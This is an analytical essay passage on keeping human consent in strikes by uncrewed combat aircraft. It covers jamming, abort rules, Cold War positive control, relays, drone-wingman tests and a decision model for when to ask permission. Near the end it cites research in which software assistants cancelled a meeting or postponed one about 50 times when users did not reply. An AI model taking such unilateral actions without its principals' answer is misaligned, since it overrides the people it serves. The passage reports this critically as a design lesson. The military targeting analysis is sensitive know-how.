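The aircraft also has to transmit again. If the defenders have an independent 30 per cent chance of intercepting each burst, they have a 51 per cent chance of intercepting at least one of two. Defenders who caught the first burst could also be more likely to catch the second, because they would know roughly where to listen.

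A single circle takes less time than a second pass, about 92 seconds for the illustrative aircraft. With one request a minute in the queueing model, that extra time raises the chance of a reply from 49 to 89 per cent for an aircraft that asked at 30 km, but only from 93 to 99 per cent for one that asked at 60 km. Circling therefore helps most inside the radar's 40 km range, where it is also most dangerous. It helps only if the request was received.

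### The 80 seconds after release

In the illustrative mission, a weapon flying at 250 metres per second takes 80 seconds to cover the last 20 km. The evidence in the request keeps ageing during that time.

| Illustrative request point | Latest time for an answer | Age of the evidence when the weapon arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 520 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 60 km | 160 seconds | 240 seconds |
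| 30 km | 40 seconds | 120 seconds |

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 112 metres in 80 seconds, so a person well clear of the launcher at release could be beside it when the weapon hits. After release, turning the aircraft around will not stop the weapon. The weapon needs either a receiver so that someone can stop it remotely, or an abort rule it can apply on its own.

Some weapons already have such a receiver. The American Small Diameter Bomb II, also called StormBreaker, is a gliding bomb with its own datalink. F-15E fighter crews released 59 of them in tests and demonstrated an abort by command, according to *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, a 2020 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Reaches Initial Operational Capability for GBU-53 SDB II* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Norwegian soldiers took control of one that an American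 F-15E had dropped and guided it to its target. So the person who can stop a weapon may not be the person who consented to the attack.

An abort requires a working link. DOT&E found that loading the encryption keys was cumbersome. Ground controllers also used several unfamiliar types of datalink equipment, so some weapons received incorrect targeting data. An abort command could fail for similar reasons.

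If a weapon continues unless someone orders it to stop, people control it only by veto after release, even if the aircraft needed consent to release it. If jamming cuts the weapon's link, the attack will proceed. Planners could instead make the weapon abort when it loses contact, but a brief fault might then end a sound attack, as it did in the Storm Shadow test.

Even a working link may leave too little time. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge while the first bomb was in flight. At least ten people died. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot saw the train with less than a second to go and couldn't divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, who studied the video, argued that the crew had longer. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia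 thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds, even on Wenz's estimate.

Those few seconds could matter a great deal. A hypothetical weapon that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared could move its point of impact by about 10 metres in one second and nearly 500 metres in seven. But someone has to notice the train, decide to stop the attack and send the command before the weapon can start turning.

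### How long a yes stays valid

An operator who approves an attack consents to attacking what the evidence showed. The approval should therefore specify the target, the place, a time limit and the evidence behind it. In the illustrative mission, an operator might consent to an attack on one tracked vehicle, as long as it stays within 50 metres of its reported position, the weapon arrives within 180 seconds of the picture, and nobody comes within 100 metres. If any of these conditions fails, the consent lapses and the aircraft must request consent again or break off.

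Consent should stay valid until the weapon arrives. With a limit of 180 seconds, consent to a request sent from 30 km would last long enough, because the weapon arrives after 120 seconds. Consent to a request sent from 60 km would still be valid at release but would expire a minute before impact. Asking earlier gives the operator more time to answer, but the consent then has to stay valid for longer.

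Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a more general rule in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, a weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as jamming or smoke spoils its evidence, but should not regain it at the first clear picture. Otherwise, an enemy could influence when the weapon attacks by interrupting the interference, and permission could switch rapidly on and off as the evidence hovers around a threshold.

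Under this proposal, the weapon loses permission as soon as a required condition fails. It regains permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input. Oktenli would also cancel a permission if the sensor picture, the target track, the navigation data, the software version or the rules in force changed before the attack.

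Taken literally, this would cancel every consent almost at once, because a camera produces a new picture many times a second. Planners have to decide which changes matter. A launcher that rolls forward five metres may not need a new decision, but one that moves 500 metres and parks outside a school does. Software then has to detect those changes, and it may miss the same things it missed before the request. For example, if it can't recognise a bus, it won't cancel the consent when a bus arrives.

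Slow recovery also lets the enemy keep permission off by jamming intermittently. If the example aircraft regains permission only after ten seconds of clear evidence, a jammer that interferes for one second in every ten could do this indefinitely. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and thinks the right recovery rule will vary by mission. The article gives no test results, so the proposal is best read as a list of things to specify and test.

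The second bomb at Grdelica shows why consent should expire. The first bomb hit the train but left the bridge standing. Clark said the pilot believed he still had to complete the mission, so he circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward, so the second bomb hit the train too. The order to destroy the bridge had not changed, but a passenger train was now on it. Members of the ICTY committee disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness, but agreed the prosecutor shouldn't investigate. A rule that cancelled permission once the train appeared would have required a new decision before the second bomb.

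### Bombers under positive control

The US Air Force adopted a no-answer rule for nuclear bombers in 1958 so that it could launch them on an early warning of Soviet attack without starting a war if the warning proved false. Crews would turn back at a set point on their route unless they had received the "go" word, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written that March. In tests, the word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft.

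At that rate, if commanders ordered 100 bombers to attack, about five would turn back by mistake. If the bombers had instead flown on unless recalled, and the recall was equally reliable, about five would have continued to their targets after a false alarm. The Air Force accepted a somewhat weaker attack to avoid an accidental nuclear one.

The system soon became known as "positive control". In April 1958, President Eisenhower asked whether bombers that reached the turning point without orders could wait there instead of going straight home. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff liked the idea, but war plans already used almost the full range of each aircraft, so only a small percentage could circle. An uncrewed aircraft designed to ask again would need to set aside fuel for the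 wait.

Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, instead describes bombers under positive control circling near Soviet territory until they received orders to attack or return. Both accounts may be right, but for different aircraft. The chiefs were discussing bombers launched in an emergency, whereas B-52s testing continuous airborne alert later that year refuelled in flight and could stay up much longer.

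Those B-52s received frequent messages that required no answer, as Burr (2010) explains in notes to an Air Force film about the test. A crew that kept hearing these messages knew that its receiver worked, so it could infer more from the absence of an attack order than from silence on an unused channel. A crew that did receive the order still had to check it with its base, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*.

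The rule depended on people following it. Burr quotes Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic lock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the bombs. Software could enforce the rule on an uncrewed aircraft, but nobody would be aboard to notice if the rule was wrong.

Positive control is a good precedent for treating silence as a refusal, but not for the rest of the exchange. The commanders had the evidence, and the bomber crews only had to listen, rather than report something they had found and ask what to do. The planners also designed the flights to avoid triggering Soviet early warning, whereas the illustrative aircraft reaches its deadline 20 km from a defended target.

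### Missiles that abandon an attack

Storm Shadow applies a no-strike rule much closer to the target. Planners program the missile before launch, and Forces News' *Storm Shadow Missiles Used Against Daesh* reports that nobody can control it, change its target or make it self-destruct afterwards. Near the target, the missile climbs and uses an infrared camera to look for a match with a stored image. If it finds no valid target, it flies to a safe crash point, according to Defense Media Network's *Storm Shadow at War*.

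AINonline's *Combat Debut for Typhoon/Storm Shadow Pairing* (2021) gives a narrower version of the rule, in which the missile diverts if it can't identify the target and there is also a high risk of harm to civilians or their property. Under this version, the missile might still attack an isolated bunker after failing to match the picture. Neither account describes a missile using its crash point in combat, so the rule's real reliability isn't public.

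The missile needs no link for this check, so jamming its communications wouldn't affect the check, though smoke or damage that changed the target's appearance might. The check also covers only whether the target matches its stored image, and a bunker can match while a family walks past the entrance. Defense Media Network reports that Storm Shadow planners wanted a two-way datalink partly because civilians might wander into view. An aircraft could use the same kind of check to cancel consent when the target no longer matches the picture the operator saw, but a match alone doesn't show that the attack is still acceptable.

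### The objection about jamming

The main military objection to a no-strike default is that it rewards jamming. If an aircraft breaks off whenever it gets no answer, an enemy can protect a launcher by blocking the link, without shooting at anything. Oktenli describes the result as a sanctuary. The request could make jamming easier, because defenders who intercept it know when to start.

Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon with full authority "simply converts uncertainty into permission" and doesn't defeat the jamming. Instead, the weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the missing evidence. It could still navigate, follow the target, pass on data or return to a set area. It might also keep permission to attack certain types of target if several independent sensors gave the same identification.

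This reply is strongest when the interference also affects the aircraft's sensors or navigation. If a jammer blocks only the datalink, the aircraft's sensors detect the target as well as before, but the aircraft loses the operator's judgement. Losing that judgement matters much less when the target is a transmitting radar than when it is a parked vehicle in a town.

Suppose the illustrative aircraft and others like it send 1,000 requests, 50 of them for targets that the operator would rightly refuse, and the link fails for one request in five, regardless of the target. If the aircraft abandoned their attacks whenever no answer came, the force would lose 190 sound attacks and prevent 10 mistaken ones. If the enemy jammed every request, it would lose 950 sound attacks and prevent 50 mistaken ones. In both cases, the force gives up 19 sound attacks for each mistake it avoids.

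Jamming therefore raises the number of lost attacks without making a mistaken attack any more acceptable. But the enemy can use decoys to raise the ratio of mistaken attacks to sound ones. If half the requests were for false targets, striking by default would produce as many mistaken attacks as sound ones. Some of those mistakes would only waste a weapon on an empty decoy, but an enemy could place decoys near civilians and then jam the operator's refusal.

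A commander who considers 19 lost sound attacks too many can authorise in advance strikes on certain types of target in certain places, instead of letting the aircraft strike whenever the link fails. A person has then given permission for those targets, and the enemy can't create that permission by cutting the link.

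## Getting approval without transmitting near the target

An aircraft keeping radio silence can still receive signals, so its operator can send it consent, a veto or a recall (an order to break off an attack already under way) without the aircraft transmitting near the target. But the operator then has to decide without the picture the aircraft would have sent. The evidence can instead come from another sensor or an earlier request, or the aircraft can send its picture over a shorter link to a relay or a crewed fighter.

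### Orders that need no answer

Listening is very hard to detect, but many receivers generate a weak signal of their own to process the incoming one, and a little of it leaks out. In 1943, the German navy wrongly came to believe that Allied aircraft were homing on this leakage from the radar-warning receivers on its U-boats. The leakage was real, but it was far weaker than a deliberate transmission, and the aircraft were actually using a new radar that those receivers couldn't detect.

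A more serious limit is that the operator can't see the aircraft's sensor data, and so sends consent without knowing whether the aircraft has found the launcher, lost its camera or crashed. The consent therefore has to be conditional, such as permission to attack a launcher within 50 metres of a given position in the next five minutes. Software on the aircraft determines whether the conditions hold. This is close to prior authorisation, except that a person gives it minutes before the attack instead of hours, and can use any evidence that has arrived since take-off.

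The operator also can't tell whether an order arrived. As with the nuclear bombers, a one-way link is much safer for giving permission than for withdrawing it, because a lost order to attack spares the target while a lost recall lets the attack go ahead. The ground station can repeat a recall without exposing the aircraft. In the illustrative mission, sending a recall every 10 seconds during the 160 seconds after the 60 km point gives the aircraft 16 chances to receive it. If each copy independently has an 80 per cent chance of failing, at least one has a 97 per cent chance of getting through. But a jammer that blocks one copy will probably block the next, so the real chance could be much lower.

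Planners can instead make consent lapse unless the ground station keeps renewing it. The operator then recalls the aircraft by stopping the renewals, and an enemy who jams them also stops the attack. But ordinary faults will cancel some attacks the operator still wants. Suppose the illustrative ground station sends a renewal every 10 seconds, one in five is lost, and consent lapses after three losses in a row. Over 16 renewals, the aircraft has about a 9 per cent chance of abandoning the attack because of these losses.

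The aircraft must also authenticate each order by checking that it came from the operator and that nobody has altered it. Otherwise, an enemy could forge a recall to save a launcher, or record a genuine consent and replay it when the launcher had gone and something else was in its place. The usual protection is a secret key that only the aircraft and the ground station hold. The ground station uses the key to calculate a short code from the message, and the aircraft repeats the calculation and compares the results. A random guess at a 32-bit code succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. If each message also contains a serial number and the time, software can reject a replay. Authentication does not show whether the sender had good evidence for the order.

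Defenders who can't read the orders may still notice when the ground station sends them, and a sudden burst of messages could reveal that an attack is close. The station can avoid this by transmitting constantly, sending dummy messages when it has nothing else to send.

### Submarine broadcasts

Since the Second World War, navies have used one-way broadcasts in which shore stations transmit and submarines only listen. Very low frequency radio waves, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, reach some way below the surface, where a submarine can pick them up with a long trailing wire. From 1943, Germany's Goliath transmitter could reach submerged U-boats at these frequencies.

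During the same war, the US Navy broadcast numbered messages to its ships and submarines on Fox schedules. Crews copied the messages without acknowledging them. A crew that received messages 41 and 43 knew it had missed 42 and could listen for a repeat, but headquarters couldn't tell which vessels had received an order. An aircraft could use serial numbers in the same way, but its operator still wouldn't know whether it had received an order.

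The US Navy later built an extremely low frequency system to reach submarines at greater depths, and operated it from 1989 to 2004. The system took about 15 minutes to send three letters, so the Navy mainly used it to tell a submarine to come closer to the surface and receive a longer message on a faster channel. A similar signal could reduce how often an uncrewed aircraft breaks radio silence. An operator with enough evidence from other sources would broadcast consent, and would ask the aircraft to send a picture only in doubtful cases.

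Submarines are good evidence that a crew can go weeks without transmitting and still receive authenticated orders, but they are a weaker precedent for attacks on newly discovered targets. The captain of an attack submarine can look through the periscope and judge whether an order still makes sense. The crew of a nuclear missile submarine doesn't need to see the targets, because planners have already chosen them. A submarine can also wait hours for a repeat, while the illustrative aircraft has only 40 seconds after it passes 30 km.

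### Who transmits and who sees the target

A broadcast can deliver the decision, but someone still has to see the target. The alternatives differ in who sees it and who risks transmitting.

| Arrangement | Who transmits | Who sees the target | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sensor confirms the target | The other sensor and the ground station | The operator, through the other sensor | The sensor and the aircraft may have found different vehicles |
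| A relay farther back carries the request | The aircraft at low power, then the relay | The operator, through the aircraft's picture | Defenders may find the relay or still intercept the aircraft |
| The aircraft asks earlier | The aircraft, far from the target | The operator, through a distant picture | People or vehicles may move after the picture |
| A nearby fighter pilot gives consent | The aircraft and the fighter, over a short link | The pilot, through the aircraft's picture or the fighter's sensors | The pilot may be too busy, or defenders may find the fighter |

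### Confirmation from another sensor

A satellite, a high-flying drone or soldiers on the ground may be able to show the operator the target while the aircraft stays silent. For example, a satellite could photograph the illustrative launcher ten minutes before the attack. The operator could then study the photograph and broadcast both consent and the launcher's position.

The ground station can also send the photograph itself without exposing the aircraft. Software on board can then compare the photograph with the camera's view, much as Storm Shadow uses its stored image, except that the photograph is minutes old instead of days or weeks old. The operator never sees the result of the comparison, so nobody can correct a wrong match.

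Matching is hard when similar vehicles are close together. Suppose the position from the satellite could be wrong by 50 metres and the aircraft's measurement by 10. The software would have to accept any similar vehicle within 60 metres, a circle of about 11,300 square metres. On a plain with one truck per square kilometre, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the circle contains another truck. In a depot with one truck for every 2,500 square metres, it would contain four or five. Confirmation from another sensor therefore works best for an isolated target, where the aircraft's software is also least likely to pick the wrong vehicle.

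A second sensor is most useful if it is a different type from the aircraft's. A painted wooden decoy may fool two cameras, but is less likely to fool both a camera and an imaging radar. But the second sensor may not be available when needed. A satellite in low orbit passes over in minutes and may not return for hours, and cloud can block its camera. A drone circling near the launcher can watch for longer, but it has to transmit its pictures from the area where transmitting is dangerous. Soldiers on the ground face the same danger when they use a radio.

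### A relay farther back

With a relay, the aircraft still sends its own request, but over a shorter distance. The power it needs falls with the square of that distance. The table below is for a request from 30 km in the illustrative mission, with the relay 50 km behind the aircraft and a crewed fighter 20 km behind it. It assumes defenders could intercept the full one-watt transmission from 200 km away. The last column assumes the very capable defender from the square-root law and an antenna that sends a hundred times more power towards the receiver than towards the target.

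| Illustrative receiver | Distance from the aircraft | Power needed | Intercept range if the antenna transmits equally in all directions | Time to send the image undetected with a directional antenna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 300 km | 1 watt | 200 km | 53 hours |
| Relay | 50 km | 0.03 watts | 33 km | 2.5 minutes |
| Crewed fighter | 20 km | 0.004 watts | 13 km | 4 seconds |

At 30 km, the relay is almost enough, but a receiver beside the target could still intercept the request, and hiding the image from the most capable defender would take longer than the 40 seconds left. From 60 km, the relay would be enough for both the request and the image, because the defender would be farther away and the aircraft would have more time.

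The relay is easier to find. In this example, it flies 80 km from the target and must send the picture to an operator 250 km away. If it transmits equally in all directions, the defenders can intercept the signal from well beyond 80 km. A narrow beam aimed up at a satellite would be harder to intercept. A non-stealthy relay aircraft would also be well within range of the illustrative radar, which can detect a conventional jet at 400 km. Using an uncrewed relay would avoid risking a crew, but the defenders could still shoot down an expensive aircraft.

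Relays may also have to translate between incompatible radios. American F-22 and F-35 fighters use different secure datalinks. In a December 2020 test, they shared operational data in both directions through other systems for the first time, according to the U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to “IoT.mil”*. The two fighters had flown for years without being able to do this, which suggests that the relay's radio range may not be the hardest part.

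### Asking earlier, then listening

The aircraft could also send its request from 150 km and then stay silent. In the illustrative mission, the operator would have 520 seconds to answer and could send a recall at any time before release. The recall makes this better than just asking early, because the operator can keep looking for new evidence after saying yes. If a soldier reports that a bus has stopped beside the launcher, the operator can call off the attack.

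Recall is of little use unless someone else is watching the target, because the operator otherwise learns nothing new after the first picture. The operator could settle the questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether the object is a launcher and whether the site is on the no-strike list, and leave the rest to the aircraft's software. But the answers that change quickly are mostly about people, such as whether anyone has walked up to the launcher. An early request would therefore tend to leave the software with the judgement that many people would most want a person to make.

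### What the US Air Force promised in 2022

The arrangement now being tested most uses a crewed fighter. The US Air Force is buying its drone wingmen through the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the service has ordered two types into production, Anduril's FQ-44 Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Their prototypes are the YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A.

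At a Pentagon briefing in November 2022, before the Air Force had chosen either design, officials explained how they expected consent to work. Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a senior Air Force planner, promised "a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. He imagined an airman responding to a list of possible targets with "live, live, die" to tell the drone which to spare and which to attack. Major General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command expected that, "at least early on", someone flying nearby would make the decision with a button or a mark on a cockpit screen.

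In Jobe's example, the drone attacks only with the pilot's consent. The pilot picks out a particular track, communicates with the drone and then has it attack, much as if the drone were an extension of the fighter's own weapons bay. Jobe also described the person as "on the loop", which could mean that the person can only veto an attack, but the drone in this example would not proceed on its own.

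The two generals' examples need very different amounts of radio traffic. If the drone and the pilot have the same numbered list, "live, live, die" takes only three bits, one for each target. But if the drone found the targets, it first has to send the list and enough evidence for the pilot to choose. In Jobe's example, the pilot may have found the target with the fighter's own sensors, so the drone can just listen without transmitting. This works better in air combat, where the fighter's radar is built to find other aircraft, than against a parked launcher, which only the drone may be close enough to see clearly.

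### The tests of 2026

The YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a "digital", or simulated, target over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which does not identify the operator, name the control link or mention emissions control. The service had made the same commitment about the earlier flights with inert weapons in its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*.

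General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the firing showed that these drones can carry out the steps of an attack "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". That description is compatible with consent if the parameters are narrow, such as one tracked aircraft in the next ten seconds. If they allowed any aircraft in a large area during the next hour, the pilot would be giving prior authorisation. White gave no examples of the parameters, so the public can't tell how much the operator decided and how much was left to the software.

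The Air Force added that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". This statement is hard to reconcile with radio silence if it means that the operator always knows what the drone is doing. It fits better if the drone only has to be able to receive orders at all times, but no one can guarantee that orders will get through jamming.

Anduril called the test an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike" in a post quoted by D'Urso (2026) in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*. The phrase may mean that the simulated target was over the horizon, or that the operator was. If the operator was, the control signals must have gone through a satellite or another relay.

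The consent probably didn't come from a pilot in a nearby fighter. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time in early October, and that the crewed fighters that flew beside the drones over the summer had not controlled them. In October, the pilot gave one drone "high-level tactical directives", which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. No weapon left the aircraft. The Air Force's description, as D'Urso quotes it, covers orders to the drone. It does not establish whether the drone sent back evidence, whether the pilot approved a simulated release, which link they used or whether either aircraft limited its transmissions.

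The link is better documented for earlier flights with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control one over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The aircraft communicated through L3Harris's BANSHEE datalinks and Pantera radios, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*, but knowing which equipment they used doesn't show how detectable it was. In a later flight, the pilot also had the drone carry out simulated attacks on threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

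The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026, over the Navy's China Lake range in California. It was also a live AIM-120 aimed at a digital target, according to D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. Before the firing, the Air Force had checked that the drone carried out operator commands precisely and that its datalink to the missile worked. That datalink doesn't connect the drone to the person giving consent. In his account of the firing, Rogoway doesn't identify the operator or the control link, or mention emissions control. The operator was plausibly on the ground, since Military Times (2026) reported that a ground operator had already controlled a YFQ-42A in flight for more than four hours.

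The YFQ-42A fired from an internal weapons bay, whereas the Fury carries its missiles under its wings. Radio silence is more valuable for a drone with internal missiles, because missiles carried outside make a larger radar echo. If they increased the illustrative drone's radar cross-section a hundredfold, the radar would detect it at about 126 km instead of 40 km. A radio burst from 60 km would then reveal much less, because the radar might already be tracking the drone.

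The three tests of 2026 show that the drones can fire a missile on a person's decision and that a fighter pilot can direct a drone in flight. They are much weaker evidence about asking for permission near a defended target, because the simulated target in the firings could not intercept anything and the account of the October flight describes no request. The most relevant test would have a silent drone find something unexpected and send a picture to a fighter pilot, who would then give or refuse consent while receivers on the ground tried to detect the exchange.

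### Whether a nearby fighter only moves the risk

Sending the request to a nearby fighter makes the drone's transmission much less dangerous. In the illustrative mission, the intercept range is two-thirds of the distance between the drone and the recipient of its request. If the drone transmits 30 km from the target, the fighter must be within 45 km of the drone, and so within 75 km of the target, for the request to go undetected by a receiver beside the target. The shorter link is also harder to jam. At equal power, a reply from a fighter 20 km away reaches the drone 225 times stronger than one from an operator 300 km away.

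The danger to the fighter depends on how far away the defenders' radar can detect it. A fighter 20 km behind the drone is 50 km from the target when the drone makes its request. If the fighter's radar cross-section is as small as the drone's, the illustrative radar can't detect it until it is within 40 km. If its cross-section is ten times larger, the radar can detect it at about 71 km, so the pilot is already exposed. The fighter can turn away after the pilot answers, but turning may expose a more reflective side of the aircraft to the radar.

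The drone can aim its request backwards, away from the target, but the fighter has to aim its reply forwards, towards both the drone and the defenders behind it. A directional antenna does little to hide a signal from receivers in its beam. In this example, the reply needs so little power that defenders 50 km away couldn't intercept it, but that margin would shrink if the fighter stayed farther back. The pilot could fly off to one side so that the beam crosses in front of the target instead of pointing at it.

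A good enough antenna could hide the request without the fighter, since sending a hundredth as much power towards the defenders would cut the intercept range to 20 km. The fighter would still offer a stronger link under jamming and a pilot with their own sensors. But the pilot has to judge the evidence while flying and fighting, which can delay the answer far more than any radio does.

Whether the arrangement shifts the risk depends on why the fighter is there. If a pilot is already escorting other aircraft or hunting enemy fighters in the area, giving consent adds a brief, weak transmission and some work. If commanders send the fighter forward only to approve the drone's attack, they put a pilot in danger just to provide that approval. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that Jobe argued in 2022 that these drones would let the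 Air Force manage risk in new ways, since close air combat can force a choice about survival that is "not a very good position to put a human American pilot into". A drone that needs a pilot within 45 km gives up part of that advantage.

The pilot would be safer if a second drone, 20 km behind the first, relayed the request while the fighter stayed 150 km or more from the target. The first drone's request would be as hard to intercept as one sent to a fighter, but the relay would have to transmit over a longer distance and could reveal its own position to the defenders. Commanders might accept that risk because no one is aboard. The fighter's sensors would no longer help identify the target, so the pilot would rely on the first drone's picture alone, as an operator on the ground would.

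## Choosing when to ask and what asking costs

Relays, nearby fighters and early requests can make asking for consent less risky, but they don't remove the risk. Planners have to decide whether a request is worth that risk and, if so, how close the aircraft should get before sending it.

### Costs and gains

A request raises the chance of losing the aircraft, because defenders may use the radio burst to locate it. If the reply is late and the aircraft breaks off by default, the force also loses an attack that the operator would have approved. The burst may prompt defenders to switch on their radars and ready their missiles, which endangers every other aircraft in the area, including crewed ones. Each request also takes operator time that another aircraft may need.

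In return, the operator may catch a wrong target, notice a change that the software missed, or know of one from another source. Consent also makes it clearer who is responsible, because a particular person saw specific evidence and approved the release.

That last gain depends on what the person contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses three variables to describe a person working with an automated weapon system: the automation's classification, the person's choice and the outcome. Its measure of responsibility depends on how these are related. If an operator approves every request, their choice has no effect on which targets the aircraft attacks, even if the records show who approved each one.

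### A model with invented values

A simple model can compare these gains and losses for the illustrative mission. A correct strike adds 100 points, a wrongful strike subtracts 1,000 and the loss of an aircraft subtracts 20. A strike is wrongful if the operator should have refused it, either because the object isn't a launcher or because of the people nearby. If no reply arrives, the aircraft doesn't strike and scores nothing. The 100 points measure the difference between destroying the launcher and leaving it alone, so a missed chance to strike needs no separate penalty.

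Let q be the share of targets that are wrong, and L the added chance that asking leads to the loss of the aircraft before weapons release. Let r be the chance of a timely reply, and c the share of wrong targets that the operator catches. Then:

Value of asking = (1 − L) × r × [100(1 − q) − 1,000q(1 − c)] − 20L

The part in square brackets is the average value of an attack once the aircraft has survived and received an answer. Striking without asking is worth 100(1 − q) − 1,000q, and aborting is worth 0. The model leaves out the danger the aircraft faces whether or not it asks.

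Suppose the aircraft asks at 60 km and 5 per cent of targets are wrong. The operator catches half of the wrong ones, so the bracket is 95 − 25, or 70. The aircraft survives the request 90 per cent of the time and gets a timely reply 93 per cent of the time, which reduces the 70 points to 58.6. Subtracting 2 points for the risk to the aircraft leaves 56.6.

| Illustrative choice | Added loss | Timely replies | Errors caught | Value if 5% of targets are wrong | Value if 15% are wrong |
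|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike without asking | – | – | – | 45 | −65 |
| Ask at 150 km | 2% | 100% | 20% | 53.5 | −34.7 |
| Ask at 60 km | 10% | 93% | 50% | 56.6 | 6.4 |
| Ask at 30 km | 20% | 49% | 70% | 27.4 | 11.7 |
| Abort | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The reply rates come from the queueing model with one request a minute. The other inputs are guesses.

### Why the best request point moves closer as doubt grows

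If no targets were wrong, asking would only lower the score. Striking without asking would score 100 points, while asking would score 97.6 at 150 km, 81.7 at 60 km and 35.2 at 30 km. Each extra percentage point of wrong targets lowers the score by 11 points for striking without asking, but by only 8.8 for asking at 150 km, 5.0 at 60 km and 1.6 at 30 km. Asking closer to the target therefore starts with a lower score but loses less as the share of wrong targets rises, so each option eventually overtakes the one before it.

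| Illustrative share of wrong targets | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1% | Strike without asking |
| 1.1% to 4.2% | Ask at 150 km |
| 4.2% to 13.5% | Ask at 60 km |
| 13.5% to 22.4% | Ask at 30 km |
| Above 22.4% | Abort |

The value of asking at 30 km holds up well when the target is uncertain, partly because the aircraft rarely attacks, surviving and getting an answer only 39 per cent of the time. The closer view also helps the operator catch more errors. If the operator caught only half the errors at 30 km, as at 60 km, the value with 15 per cent of targets wrong would fall from 11.7 to about zero.

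In this example, a faster answer would improve a late request much more than a better-hidden radio would. With 5 per cent of targets wrong, the model's value for a request at 30 km would rise from 27.4 to 39.2 if all the added danger were removed, and to 60 if a timely reply were guaranteed.

### Research on consulting a slow operator

Engineers have studied similar choices for machines that nobody is shooting at. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, gave a general formula for the value of handing a decision to a person:

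Expected value = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision, and W(t) is the penalty for having waited that long. The illustrative mission's model is a crude version of this, in which waiting carries no penalty until the release point and an answer after it has no value.

The formula came out of failures in software assistants that Scerri and colleagues had built for a research group at the University of Southern California. One of the assistants' jobs was to determine whether each person would attend a meeting. At first, an assistant that decided to ask its user would wait indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then gave users five minutes to reply, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran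 out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that software should plan a whole sequence in advance, such as asking, delaying and then deciding, and should compare the drawbacks of each step. An armed aircraft that strikes when time runs out takes a serious action only because nobody answered, like software that cancels a meeting when it gets no reply. Circling is like postponing the meeting, which is reasonable once but not 50 times.

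Pachter, Darbha and Chandler, in *Sequential Inspection Using Loitering*, studied how long an aircraft should wait. A small drone visits a series of objects and sends the operator a picture of each. It circles for up to a chosen time, u. If an answer arrives by then, it scores one point for a second look. Otherwise, it moves on. Circling uses up the drone's reserve of flying time, c, so a long wait at one object leaves less time for the others. If τ is the operator's delay, the best expected score from object i onwards is:

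Vᵢ(c) = the maximum over u of { P(τ > u) × Vᵢ₊₁(c − u) + P(τ ≤ u) × E[1 + Vᵢ₊₁(c − τ) | τ ≤ u] }

The first term is for moving on without an answer, and the second is for receiving one. The drone can solve the problem backwards from the last object, where it should wait as long as its reserve lasts.

In the numerical example, with up to 20 objects and delays of up to 200 time units, the best waiting time was shorter when more objects remained. The exact pattern of delays made little difference, but underestimating the maximum delay significantly reduced the number of second looks. Overestimating it did almost no harm, though this may not hold near a defended target, where extra waiting has consequences beyond fuel use. The score also counts any timely answer as a success, whether or not the operator was right.

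*Operator Aided Decision Processes for UAVs in a Stochastic Environment* (Baker, Girard and colleagues, 2008), from the same group, accounts for operator errors. It models an operator looking for a feature, such as a weapon, in pictures from small drones. The operator may miss the feature, report one that isn't there, or be unable to see it from the camera's angle. Software decides whether to send the drone back for another look based on the operator's answer, the delay, the remaining fuel, the number of objects left and the expected value of a second picture.

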